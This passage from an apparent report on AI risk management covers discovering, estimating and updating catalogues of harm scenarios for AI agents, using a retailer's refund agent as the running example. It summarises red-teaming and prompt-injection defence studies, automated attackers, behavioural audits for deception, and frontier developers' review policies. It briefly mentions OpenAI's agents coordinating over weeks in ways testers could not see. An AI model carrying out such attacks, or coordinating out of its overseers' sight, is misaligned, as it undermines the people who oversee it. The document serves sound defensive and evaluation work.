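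The wording of the imagined failure matters too. If the prompt is only "The agent has failed", people are likely to repeat scenarios already in the catalogue. A better prompt for the retailer would be: "It is next March. The agent has paid out $40,000 too much and no monitor has raised an alert. What happened?" This rules out scenarios that the monitors would have caught. People can then work backwards from each answer by repeatedly asking how it might occur, as in the fishbone method that Koessler and Schuett recommend.

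### Testing the list and searching beyond it

In catalogue-led red-teaming, testers try to cause harms already in the catalogue, while in open-ended red-teaming they look for any harm within the system's scope, including harms with no entry. Catalogue-led testing is worthwhile because an organisation needs to know whether its defences work against listed harms such as fraud, but a good result doesn't make the catalogue more complete.

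Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts to cause the retailer's four listed harms, and 150 succeed. After engineers improve the defences, the testers repeat the attempts and only ten succeed. The success rate has fallen from 15% to 1%, but the catalogue still has the same four entries. Another team spends 100 sessions looking for anything that goes wrong and finds six harmful cases: four duplicate refunds, one gift card issued twice and one ordinary fraud. Its success rate is only 6%, but it has found two kinds of failure that were missing from the catalogue, the duplicate refunds and the duplicate gift card.

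The useful count is therefore the number of distinct failures an exercise finds that aren't in the catalogue. If *C* is the set of scenarios in the catalogue and *F* is the set the exercise finds, this count is the size of *F* \ *C*. A second exercise that finds the set *G* adds only *G* \ (*F* ∪ *C*), the scenarios in neither *F* nor *C*, so a method that keeps finding the same failures soon adds nothing, however often it succeeds.

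A defence can lower the attack success rate and still leave most distinct vulnerabilities in place. *AutoPI* (2026) compares three defences against prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains instructions meant to misdirect it. PI-Guard lowered the attack success rate most but removed only 12.5% of the distinct vulnerabilities, while MELON removed 18.8%. None of the three reduced the number of attack methods that worked. *AutoPI* therefore recommends reporting coverage alongside the success rate.

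Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) conclude in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* that instructions implicitly limit which harms a red-teaming exercise can reveal. They reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. Some instructions asked testers only to make the AI behave badly, while others named a single risk and gave detailed criteria for it.

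They also tested how the wording of the instructions affects attack success. Starting from five real sets of instructions, they wrote 45 versions covering three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. An attacking model generated 100 attempts from each version, and the researchers ran each attempt against five target models, for 22,500 attempts in all. The broadest and most specific descriptions of a risk both led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they explicitly defined harm.

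This doesn't establish which instructions are best for finding missing scenarios. Feffer and colleagues measured success rates, which can rise when an attacker repeats one effective approach. Even their broadest instructions named a kind of harm, such as physical harm. The attacker was also a model, although the original instructions had been written for people. The retailer could test this itself by giving half its testers the catalogue and the other half only a description of what the agent can do, then comparing the distinct failures each group finds.

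The way the retailer pays testers can also narrow their search. If it pays for every successful attempt, a tester who finds one weakness has a reason to keep using it. Paying only for the first report of each distinct failure would reward testers for looking for new ones.

### Automated searches and behavioural audits

An automated attacker can easily make thousands of attempts, but it may keep repeating whatever works. *AutoPI* cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to resist generated attacks that clustered around two templates. The success rate of attacks from a family the model had not seen then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. According to *AutoPI*, Google DeepMind now rewards its automated attacker for fundamentally different approaches rather than new wordings, and OpenAI requires its attacker not to settle on a single style.

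Rewarding variety requires a way to measure it, and that measure may depend on an existing list. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a coverage score that counts how many of six threat categories a search triggers. A search could get the highest score without finding anything outside those six. The paper also describes a novelty score, based on how far a finding is from known examples and public benchmarks. A strangely worded fraud might score well on novelty even though the retailer's catalogue already includes fraud, while a duplicate payment, which the catalogue omits, might score badly because it is a familiar software fault.

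*Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) automates the search for security failures in an AI agent and compares a single optimised search with groups of three simpler ones. Its counts are small but useful.

| Search | Reported findings | Verified attacks | Types among the verified attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One optimised search, 180 seconds | 26 | 5 | Write |
| Three simple searches, same random seed, 60 seconds each | 7 | 3 | Write, email |
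| Three simple searches, different strategies | 16 | 2 | Write, secret |
| One simple search, 180 seconds | 0 | 0 | None |

The optimised search found the most attacks but only one type. Each group of simple searches found that type and a different second one, so the three successful approaches together found three types. An organisation that chose only the approach with the most verified attacks would have missed two types. The numbers are too small to show that using a variety of strategies is generally better, and the optimised search differed from the others in more than its lack of variety. Only ten of the 49 reported findings were real, so somebody had to discard the other 39.

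The same work shows that a search's results can depend heavily on what it counts as new. Its algorithm, Go-Explore, stores situations it has reached and returns to them to explore further. When it distinguished situations only by the tools used, it found six verified attacks of three types. When it used two more detailed ways of distinguishing them, it found none, possibly because small differences made too many similar situations count as new.

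Behavioural audits cover a wider range of conduct than security attacks do. In Petri, an open-source tool Anthropic released in October 2025, a researcher writes a short description of a situation to investigate. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates tool results over many turns, and a judge model scores the transcript for behaviours such as deception. Because the auditor can produce exchanges the researcher had not planned, the method is more exploratory than a fixed set of questions.

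The starting descriptions still determine which situations Petri tests, and the judge's list of behaviours determines what the judge scores. Such an audit would find the retailer's repeated refund only if the auditor simulated a payment whose confirmation never arrived and the judge flagged the second payment as harmful. To learn whether the audit had found anything new, staff would have to group the flagged transcripts into distinct failures and compare those with the catalogue, not just count the transcripts.

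### From a finding to a catalogue entry

Suppose a tester disconnects the network just after the payment service has refunded a $35 lamp, and the agent issues the refund again. The catalogue improves more if staff work out what other cases have the same cause than if an engineer just fixes this one and closes the report.

They first have to generalise from the lamp. "Duplicate refund for a lamp" is too narrow, and "agent makes payment errors" is too broad to monitor. They can find out which details matter by changing one at a time. If the duplicate refund also happens with a kettle and with a gift card, but not when the confirmation arrives, the scenario is "agent repeats a payment because it received no confirmation of the first". They can also check whether the agent repeats other actions, such as ordering a replacement.

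Experts can disagree about which failure mode a scenario shows. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reports a test in which eight specialists in responsible AI matched 24 written scenarios to defined failure modes, with four specialists per scenario. In six scenarios, at least three of the four chose a failure mode that the researchers had not designed the scenario to show. Similarly, one staff member at the retailer could file the lamp under "network fault" and another under "agent error", and they would count it as two failures, so agreeing on the path to harm is more useful than agreeing on a label.

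According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a well-formed scenario should state the initiating hazard, the conditions that must already hold, the events in causal order, the points where safeguards may work or fail, and the final harm. A catalogue entry used for monitoring also needs telemetry and a test.

| Part of the entry | Repeated payment after a lost confirmation |
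|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent can pay customers and resends orders that get no reply |
| Conditions | The payment service pays every order it receives, including repeats |
| Events | The service pays; the confirmation is lost; the software times out and resends the order; the service pays again |
| Safeguard that may fail | A unique refund number, which lets the service reject a repeat |
| Harm | The retailer loses the second payment |
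| Telemetry | Purchase number, refund number, time-outs and the payment service's own records |
| Test | Block a confirmation on purpose, with the safeguard on and off, and check who receives an alert |

The test should use a gift card as well as a refund, so that engineers don't build a rule that recognises only the original case. It should also include a customer who returns two $35 lamps and is owed two refunds, to check that the monitor doesn't flag her. Keeping these cases in the regular test set lets staff check that a later change hasn't brought the fault back.

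Language models can write the first draft of such an entry. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) includes a template with fields for the failure's name, a one-sentence definition, a specific mechanism to detect or prevent it, word-for-word evidence from the session's records, other failures considered, and the model's confidence. The template also lets the model answer that the records contain no adequately supported failure, since it may otherwise invent one.

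Under the template, each session has one primary failure, the one whose prevention would most have reduced the harm. Staff updating a catalogue should examine the other failures too. In the lamp session, the log might also have recorded the duplicate payment as a single refund. That error would have done less harm than the payment but would have kept the fault hidden.

### What experts and red teams still miss

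Experts who work on the same kind of system often overlook the same risks. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), many exercises concentrate on the model and neglect the larger system around it, most AI experts don't consider insiders a threat, and most testing uses only English. Hiring another specialist with the same background will do little to fill these gaps. The retailer would probably learn more from someone who has run a payments system, even if they have never tested a language model.

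Test sessions are also short compared with the time an agent is in use. The exercises Feffer and colleagues reviewed lasted between thirty minutes and two weeks. The coordination among OpenAI's agents developed over weeks and across many runs, so a tester who spent an afternoon with one agent could not have seen it. Most practitioners in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* studied single exchanges, although longer conversations revealed failures that tests of single exchanges missed.

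*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) notes that it is often unclear how to search for failures that emerge only in rare or critical situations. If a confirmation is lost once in 10,000 refunds, 500 ordinary test sessions with one refund each have only about a 5% chance of including such a case. Testers can create this condition by interrupting each connection in turn, even if they don't know what will happen, but they can't do this for a condition that nobody has thought of.

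An automated judge may pass a new failure as harmless, and probably would if it were given only the polite conversation about the lamp. The retailer can reduce this risk by comparing account balances before and after each test, and by having people review a random sample of the runs that the judge passed. If 2% of those runs contained harm, a sample of 150 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one harmful run. The reviewers would still have to recognise the harm, so they should include people from outside the team that wrote the judge's criteria.

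Findings may also stay inside the organisation that made them. Feffer and colleagues found that some researchers withhold their instructions to prevent misuse, while other reports mention red-teaming without describing the instructions. Readers then can't tell where the testers looked. Developers have good reason to keep working attacks secret, but another organisation can update its catalogue if it knows the conditions, the harm and the sign to monitor. The retailer could tell other shops that a lost confirmation can cause a second payment, and which records show it, without explaining how to trigger the fault on purpose.

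## Estimating how many scenarios remain unfound

After the hazard analysis, the workshops and the red-teaming, the retailer's staff have to decide whether to keep searching. They can get some indication of how much is missing from the repetition in their findings, but not from the length of their list. The more two independent teams' lists overlap, the fewer scenarios probably remain unfound. Biologists developed formulas from this idea to count animals, and software engineers have used them since the 1970s to estimate how many defects remain.

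### Overlap between two searches

Suppose one team finds 30 scenarios and another, working separately, finds 24, with 18 on both lists. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all scenarios, the total is 40, since 24 is 60% of 40. Together the teams found 36 scenarios (30 + 24 − 18), so about four remain unfound.

This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, the simplest form of capture–recapture. Biologists catch and mark *n*₁ animals, release them, catch *n*₂ animals later and count the *m* that carry a mark. The estimated population is

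*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

The formula works even if one team is better at finding scenarios than the other. If the teams find each scenario with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, their lists should contain about *Np*₁ and *Np*₂ scenarios, with about *Np*₁*p*₂ on both. The probabilities then cancel out.

The estimate requires that the set of scenarios stays the same between the two searches, which fails if the retailer switches to a new model halfway through. It also requires that each team is equally likely to find any scenario, that the teams search independently, and that staff recognise when two entries describe the same scenario. The table shows what happens when these conditions fail, with the teams' totals kept at 30 and 24.

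| Situation | True total | Matches counted | Estimated total | Estimated missing | Actually missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold | 40 | 18 | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 further scenarios are invisible to both teams | 60 | 18 | 40 | 4 | 24 |
| The teams compare notes | 40 | 22 | 33 | 1 | 8 |
| The teams divide the work between them | 40 | 15 | 48 | 9 | 1 |
| Staff overlook six of the 18 matches | 40 | 12 | 60 | 18 | 4 |

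The invisible scenarios are the most serious problem, because the teams' lists would look the same if those scenarios didn't exist. Two teams of language-model specialists who have never seen the payment service's records could both miss every scenario that involves a lost confirmation. Two automated red-teamers built on the same language model could easily miss the same scenarios too.

Scenarios that are merely hard to find have a similar effect. Suppose the 20 extra scenarios each have a 10% chance of appearing on each team's list. The teams would then typically find 32 and 26 scenarios, with about 18 in common. The estimated total would be 46 instead of the true 60, so staff would expect about six unfound scenarios when there were about 20.

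If the teams divide the work or know different things, their lists will overlap less and the estimate will be too high. The retailer should still choose varied teams, since an overestimate only leads staff to search for longer than necessary.

Another way to check a search is to plant faults for it to find. Mills proposed this for software in 1972. If someone hides ten faults in a test copy of the retailer's system, testers might find eight of them along with 24 real ones. Assuming the testers also found 80% of the real faults, the real total is about 30. The person hiding the faults can choose areas that the testers tend to neglect. However, later researchers found it difficult to plant faults that resembled natural ones, and argued that planted faults were much easier to find. A high score on planted faults can therefore make a search look better than it is.

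### Results from software inspections

In a software inspection, several people read the same document separately and list its defects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested six estimators on data from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, where software professionals had inspected eight requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects each. It compared the estimated number of defects with the actual number for groups of different sizes.

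The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no estimator met the researchers' standard of a median error within 20% and no extreme overestimates. The best one for three inspectors was the jackknife estimator, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Its median error was −27%, so it would typically estimate about 22 defects in a document that has 30. The researchers recommend it for larger groups too.

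Those errors may understate the problem for hazard catalogues. The known defects in NASA's own documents were those found later in development, so the "actual" number also omits any that nobody ever found. A requirements document also has a fixed text that every inspector reads in full, but nobody can read everything an AI agent might do.

The two-person formula also fails when the two lists have nothing in common, because it then divides by zero. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method* (Briand, El Emam and Freimut, 1998) reports that it produced no estimate for 29% of the pairs of inspectors. A different estimator had less bias but once gave four times the true number of defects.

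In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found that the method underestimated remaining faults, and they proposed a correction based on past experience. To apply such a correction to hazards, an organisation would need earlier assessments for which it later learned the true number of scenarios, and hardly any organisation has these. Practical experience with capture-recapture is limited even in software. In *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues concluded that most studies had evaluated the estimators and that reports of their application were still needed.

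Inspectors' own judgement may work about as well. Briand and colleagues cite research in which inspectors' estimates of how much they had found had a median error of zero. This is surprising given how badly people judged the missing branches of the fault tree, but a median of zero is compatible with large errors in both directions. The inspectors had also just searched the document themselves, whereas the people in the fault-tree experiments read someone else's list.

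The retailer should use more than two lists. If six members of staff each write down scenarios before any discussion, as in the first round of a Delphi exercise, their lists are the best data it will get for an estimate. Once staff have seen each other's entries, the overlap between their lists is no longer much use for estimating.

### Scenarios seen only once

Staff can also make an estimate from a single series of findings. Suppose they review 200 sessions in which the agent caused harm, assign each session to one scenario, and find that 12 scenarios appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next harmful session will show a new scenario is the number of scenarios seen once, *f*₁, divided by the number of observations:

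*f*₁ / *n* = 12 / 200 = 6%

Of the 200 sessions, 12 have a scenario that appears in none of the other 199. The next session will be compared with 200 sessions instead of 199, which is almost the same test, so the chance that its scenario is new is about 12 in 200, or 6%. Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, according to his colleague I. J. Good, whose account Böhme's *STADS* (2018) cites.

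The other 94% is an estimate of *c*, the share of harmful events that the catalogue covers, provided that staff have added every scenario they saw and that the 200 sessions are a fair sample of all harmful sessions. Such samples are seldom fair, because the retailer knows only about harm that a monitor flagged or somebody reported. If duplicate refunds don't appear in the sample, the estimate won't account for them, however often they occur.

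The 6% doesn't reveal how many scenarios are missing, since it could come from one fairly common scenario or hundreds of very rare ones. The statistician Anne Chao devised a lower bound for the total number of kinds, using the number seen once, *f*₁, and the number seen twice, *f*₂:

total ≥ number seen + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

If the 200 sessions contain 45 different scenarios, with 12 seen once and 8 seen twice, the formula adds 144/16 = 9, for a total of at least 54. If all the scenarios were equally common, the added term would equal the expected number of unseen ones. In practice some are rarer than others, and the rarest are the most likely to be unseen, so the real number of unseen scenarios is usually higher. The bound holds on average, but it can exceed the true total in a particular sample, especially if *f*₂ is very small.

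Böhme applied these estimates to fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. He treats each kind of program behaviour as a species and uses Good–Turing to estimate the chance that the next input will reveal a new kind. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains how this estimate puts an upper limit on the chance of an error even when testing has found none. An input that exposed the first error would show a new kind of behaviour, so the error can't be more likely than new behaviour.

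The retailer could use the same reasoning without first recognising any harm, by grouping test sessions according to the sequence of calls the agent makes to other services. "Order refund, time-out, order refund again" would count as a new sequence even if the session was logged as a success. If 12 of the sequences in 200 sessions appeared only once, the next session would have about a 6% chance of showing a new one. This estimate covers only the risk from harms that produce a new sequence. It could miss bad advice given in a polite conversation, which might not involve any calls.

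### When a search finds nothing new

If no scenario appears exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, which is too optimistic for a small sample. The rule of three gives an upper limit instead. After *n* sessions with nothing new, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a session shows a new scenario is about 3/*n*. For 100 sessions the bound is 3%, because if each session had a 3% chance of showing a new scenario, the chance of seeing none in 100 sessions would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Kaplan and Garrick used the same kind of calculation to show how little a clean record proves about rare accidents.

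If the retailer's agent handles 10,000 sessions a month, an upper bound of 3% would still allow up to 300 sessions a month with a scenario nobody has recorded. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, staff would need to review 30,000 sessions without finding a new scenario.

The rule also assumes that sessions are independent and resemble live use. If ten testers each make ten nearly identical attempts, the 100 sessions may provide little more information than ten independent ones, for which the upper bound is 26%. Testers who run one agent at a time will learn nothing about coordination like that among OpenAI's agents, however many sessions they run.

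An adversary deliberately breaks the assumption that future sessions will resemble past ones. A weakness that ordinary customers trigger once in 10,000 sessions can appear in every session run by a fraudster who has discovered it. When the retailer fixes it, the fraudster will look for another, so the pattern changes again. An estimate from ordinary use therefore applies only to accidents and unplanned misuse. An estimate from red-teaming depends on how well the testers imitate real attackers, who may have more time and a stronger motive.

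None of these methods accounts for how much damage a scenario does. Suppose 30,000 sessions without a new scenario put the upper limit on the chance of one at one in 10,000 per session. If the worst unseen scenario costs $80, the upper limit on expected loss is less than one cent per session. If it exposes every customer's records and costs $20 million, the limit is $2,000 per session. The session data could be the same in both cases, so the retailer has to decide separately how bad an unseen event could be and restrict the agent's access accordingly.

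### Unknown scenarios in automated driving

ISO 21448, a safety standard for automated driving, covers dangers that can arise even when no part has failed, for example because a car's software misinterprets an unusual situation on the road. It sorts scenarios into four groups, according to whether they are known or unknown and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

Developers have to evaluate known scenarios one by one. They have to use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains. The size of each group represents the number of scenarios in it, not the risk they pose, so a developer could discover many unknown scenarios and still leave most of the risk in place.

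*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a research review, notes that the SOTIF standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but gives no numerical targets. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes how a developer that has chosen a target can estimate how many kilometres of driving data it needs. By the rule of three, showing that a hazardous event happens less than once per million kilometres requires three million kilometres of driving without such an event.

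Researchers have also compared the search for driving scenarios to collecting coupons, where the question is how many random draws it takes to get at least one of each kind. *Navigating Dimensionality through State Machines in Automotive System Validation* (2024) mentions versions in which some kinds are rarer than others or the number of kinds is unknown, and both complications apply to missing scenarios.

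*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) applied the coupon approach to drone recordings of German motorways. Software grouped three-second traffic scenes into categories. The researchers then added an imaginary unseen category and simulated how many scenes they would need for a 95% chance of seeing every category, including the new one. In an earlier study with artificial data, 2,991 scenes were needed when the new category made up one scene in 1,000, almost exactly the 3,000 given by the rule of three.

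With real traffic, the number of scenes needed rose from 3,853 when the software sorted them into 64 categories to 29,986 with 128 categories and 35,773 with 253. The researchers had about 14,000 scenes, which would be enough for 64 categories but far too few for 128. The jump probably comes from the very rare categories that finer sorting creates. A category with one example among the 9,841 scenes used for training would by itself require nearly 30,000 scenes. The figures are approximate because the researchers ran fewer simulations than their own formula required. They had also balanced the data so that lane changes to the left, lane changes to the right and cars keeping to their lane each made up about a third of the scenes, which means the categories' frequencies don't match those on the road.

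Organisations that assess AI systems have the same problem, but no agreed unit for counting scenarios. If the retailer's staff file everything under "payment error" or "bad advice", they will soon stop finding new scenarios, and every estimate will suggest that almost none remain. If they count a duplicate refund for a lamp and one for a kettle as separate scenarios, nearly every finding will appear only once and the list will seem endless. Even in the NASA data, where all the defects were known, two people had to merge duplicate entries by hand. The retailer should decide what counts as one scenario before the search begins, preferably by separating two cases only if they need different monitors. It should then repeat the estimate with finer and coarser divisions to see how much the result changes.

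*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) raises the possibility that the events that trigger hazardous behaviour in driving are mostly very rare but extremely numerous, in which case finding enough of them may cost more than any developer can afford. For example, 10,000 scenarios that each occur once in ten million kilometres would together cause a hazardous event every 1,000 kilometres. A developer who drives 100,000 kilometres would find about 100 of them, and fixing all 100 would lower the overall rate by only 1%. Limiting where or how fast the car may drive would then probably reduce risk more than extending the list.

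### Applications to language models

Published examples of these estimators in AI red-teaming from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* comes fairly close, since one of its measures is a discovery rate, the number of distinct confirmed vulnerabilities found per unit of time. But the discovery rate can fall either because few vulnerabilities remain or because the search keeps returning to the same ones. If the red team also recorded how many times it found each vulnerability, it could calculate a Good–Turing estimate with almost no extra work. That estimate wouldn't fully distinguish the two cases, because a repetitive search also produces few vulnerabilities that appear only once.

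Other researchers have used the estimators to study what language models can produce. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates how many different meanings a model's answers to a single prompt could have, including meanings that haven't appeared in the sample. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a refined version of Good–Turing to estimate how much of a model's knowledge, such as mathematical theorems, has not yet appeared in its outputs. In both cases researchers can draw as many samples as they like from an unchanging model under fixed conditions, which suits the estimators far better than a few weeks of red-teaming by people who learn as they go.

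*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that, within one field of application, the number of recurring failure modes discovered increases no faster than the logarithm of the number of failures observed. Under logarithmic growth, if 100 failures revealed ten modes and 1,000 revealed 15, then 10,000 would reveal about 20. The catalogue would never be finished, but keeping up with it would be manageable. Testing this requires counting the modes found in samples of increasing size from a single setting, which the paper acknowledges nobody has yet done. An organisation with a large log of classified failures could do this in an afternoon, and the resulting curve would show whether its discovery of new modes was levelling off.

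### Forecasting a behaviour that already has a name

Developers can forecast better when they know which behaviour they are looking for. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) asked in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* how often a model would do something specific, such as explain how to make chlorine gas, when it received far more queries than in testing. A model that refuses a harmful request may still comply once in many thousands of attempts, so they measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer would show the behaviour, rather than only whether one answer did.

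The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of queries grew. Jones and colleagues took the ten highest values from a small test, transformed them so that the relationship was roughly straight, fitted a line, and extended it to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their tests of the most dangerous single query, the method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

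Such forecasts can reveal risks that a small test would miss. If each query has a one in 100,000 chance of producing the harmful answer, a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly find nothing, but 500,000 queries have a more than 99% chance of producing it at least once.

Jones and colleagues' method can't estimate how many behaviours are missing from a catalogue, because it starts with a test for whether an answer shows a particular behaviour. Nobody can write that test for a behaviour they haven't thought of. Like the Good–Turing estimate, the method also relies on live queries resembling the test queries and on adversaries not adapting.

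The two kinds of estimate are useful at different times. Before anyone at the retailer has thought of a lost confirmation, the overlap between lists can suggest that more scenarios remain unfound. Once the repeated refund is in the catalogue, the retailer can measure how often the agent resends an order for different kinds of request and forecast the number of duplicates in its busiest week. Jones and colleagues suggest updating such forecasts with data from live use to estimate how much longer a system can run at low risk.

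## Revising the catalogue and its monitors over time

The retailer's estimate of how many scenarios remain unfound applies to its agent as it was during the search. Within a few months, staff may have given the agent a new model, more tools and a different group of customers. The estimate, the catalogue and the monitors would then all be based on a system that no longer exists.

### How an adequate catalogue develops gaps

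Suppose at launch in March the retailer's catalogue covers every scenario that matters, including the repeated refund, and each has a working monitor. The table shows five changes the retailer makes by October.

| Change | New scenario | Why the existing monitors miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version, which handles several returned items in one refund order | The order includes an item the customer kept | The total refunded is still no more than the total paid |
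| A tool for issuing discount codes | A customer spends a code given as compensation, then returns the goods for the full price | The refund rule counts money and ignores codes |
| Permission to change delivery addresses | Somebody with a stolen password has a replacement sent elsewhere | The agent opens only the account that is logged in |
| Business customers, whose employees share an account | One employee reads a colleague's private order | Both employees use the same account |
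| Customers' own AI assistants, which contact the agent for them | An assistant accepts store credit that the customer would have refused | The amount is correct and every message is polite |

A manager would not see any of these as a safety decision. Each new part can also interact with every part already there. An agent connected to five services has ten pairs of services that could interact badly, and a sixth service adds five more pairs. In the discount-code scenario, the codes and the refunds each work properly on their own, and the problem comes from their interaction.

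Monitors can also stop working while the catalogue stays correct. For example, if the payment provider renames the field for the purchase number, the refund rule can no longer compare purchase numbers. The catalogue still lists the repeated refund, but that scenario no longer has a working monitor, even though the retailer has changed nothing.

### Reviews prompted by the calendar, a change or an incident

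The chemical industry has long experience of keeping hazard analyses current. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, requires employers who handle large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals to analyse the hazards of each process. Employers must first compile written information on the chemicals, technology and equipment, which later reviewers can compare with the plant. At least every five years, a team must update and revalidate the analysis so that it matches the current process. According to a guide by Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, the team must include somebody who knows the method of analysis and somebody with experience of the process. A parallel federal rule, reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, sets the same interval.

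OSHA (2019) told a correspondent that a long shutdown could not delay and restart the five-year deadline. This is sensible because people and equipment can change while a plant is idle.

The same regulation requires a full review at least every five years, but a change or an incident can prompt a review sooner. Employers must assess how a change would affect safety before they make it, unless they are replacing a part with one that meets the same specification. They must also begin investigating an incident within 48 hours if it caused a catastrophic release or could reasonably have caused one.

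A scheduled review can find changes that nobody reported and small ones that have added up, but a team may check the existing entries without asking what is missing. In 2013 a heat exchanger ruptured at the Williams olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana, killing two workers. Valves that the company had installed in 2001 could cut the exchanger off from its pressure relief. The plant was required to revalidate its hazard analysis every five years, so at least two revalidations were due before the rupture, yet the danger remained. In its 2016 case study, the US Chemical Safety Board found weaknesses both in how the company had managed the change and in its hazard analyses. The accident shows that a fatal hazard can persist through the required review cycle, but not how often this happens, because the Board doesn't investigate plants where a review found the problem in time.

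A review prompted by a change comes much sooner, while the people who made the change still remember what they did. But somebody first has to recognise that the change needs a review. The exemption for like-for-like parts is reasonable for a pump but risky for a language model. An engineer could easily regard a new model version as like-for-like because it may accept the same inputs and return the same format, but it can behave differently in thousands of situations that no specification covers. The retailer should treat every new model version as a change, along with new tools, permissions, groups of users and connections to other agents. It also needs suppliers to announce their changes in advance.

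Incidents provide information that the other triggers can't, because they really happened. They also make people act. OpenAI last updated its published rules on severe risks in April 2025. In August 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that the company was rewriting them and had made a new form of monitoring, which requires roughly 20% more computing, mandatory for its most capable training runs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the urgency: the breach, and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have crossed a threshold for hacking ability. The revision was therefore prompted by both an incident and a change to the system.

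The drawback is that somebody may have to suffer harm first. Recording near misses avoids this. For example, the agent might issue a second refund that the bank rejects because the customer's card has expired. The retailer loses nothing, but the payment service logs an ordinary rejection, so staff will miss the warning unless they review rejected refunds.

### Update duties for AI developers

The EU's Code of Practice uses all three triggers. A company that signs it must assess its safety framework at least every 12 months once a model is on the market. It must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model that hasn't changed. An update is due sooner if the company has good reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples include further training, additional tools, new uses,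 serious incidents and near misses. California's SB-53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days.

The companies' own frameworks add to these duties. The table covers the latest published versions as of early December 2026.

| Framework | Regular review | Review after a change | How a new kind of risk enters |
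|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Risk report every three to six months | Separate analysis of a significantly more capable public model, or of an internal model with significantly greater risks | Chief executive and a designated safety officer propose; board approves |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Framework reviewed at least yearly | Safety review before a model moves to its next stage | Senior leaders decide, with advice from an internal safety group |
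| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Yearly minimum under California law | Evaluations meant to give early warning of dangerous abilities | New version of the framework |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the most detailed timetable. The company must publish its analysis of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, so the deadline doesn't apply if nobody recognises the new risk. A new tool for an old model doesn't clearly trigger a separate analysis either, because both conditions for an analysis depend on how a model compares with earlier ones. The regular reports partly make up for this, since each must describe noteworthy changes in the company's safeguards. The outside review that Anthropic commissions about once a year checks whether the company followed its procedures, so it can't be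 expected to find a missing scenario.

Each report must also state the criteria the company used to choose which catastrophic risks to assess. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, goes further in its chapter on misaligned models, where one of eight claims is that the threat modelling is sufficient. Putting this claim of completeness in writing gives reviewers something definite to challenge in every later report. The policy changes listed in the report concern thresholds, coverage dates, redactions and review procedures, and none adds a new kind of catastrophe.

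OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a risk most closely only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A newly identified danger has trouble meeting the measurability criterion because nobody has yet built a way to measure it. The framework has a separate research list for risks that don't meet all the criteria, but this helps only if staff keep working on the list.

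OpenAI's framework also shows that a yearly review may change little. The April 2025 text stood for 16 months before the company announced the rewrite, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied it in September 2026. No replacement seems to have appeared by early December. Meanwhile, the company added rules outside the framework. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Anthropic has an even earlier check, assessing the safety of significant advances in its algorithms, and their effect on monitoring, before it uses them in training, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

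Google DeepMind adds risks to its Frontier Safety Framework by issuing new versions. According to the dates on its *The Frontier Safety Framework* page, the four versions came out roughly seven to nine months apart. The September 2025 version added harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) then introduced a further set of capability levels to track in certain domains. By October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) was using these levels alongside the older ones to assess the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

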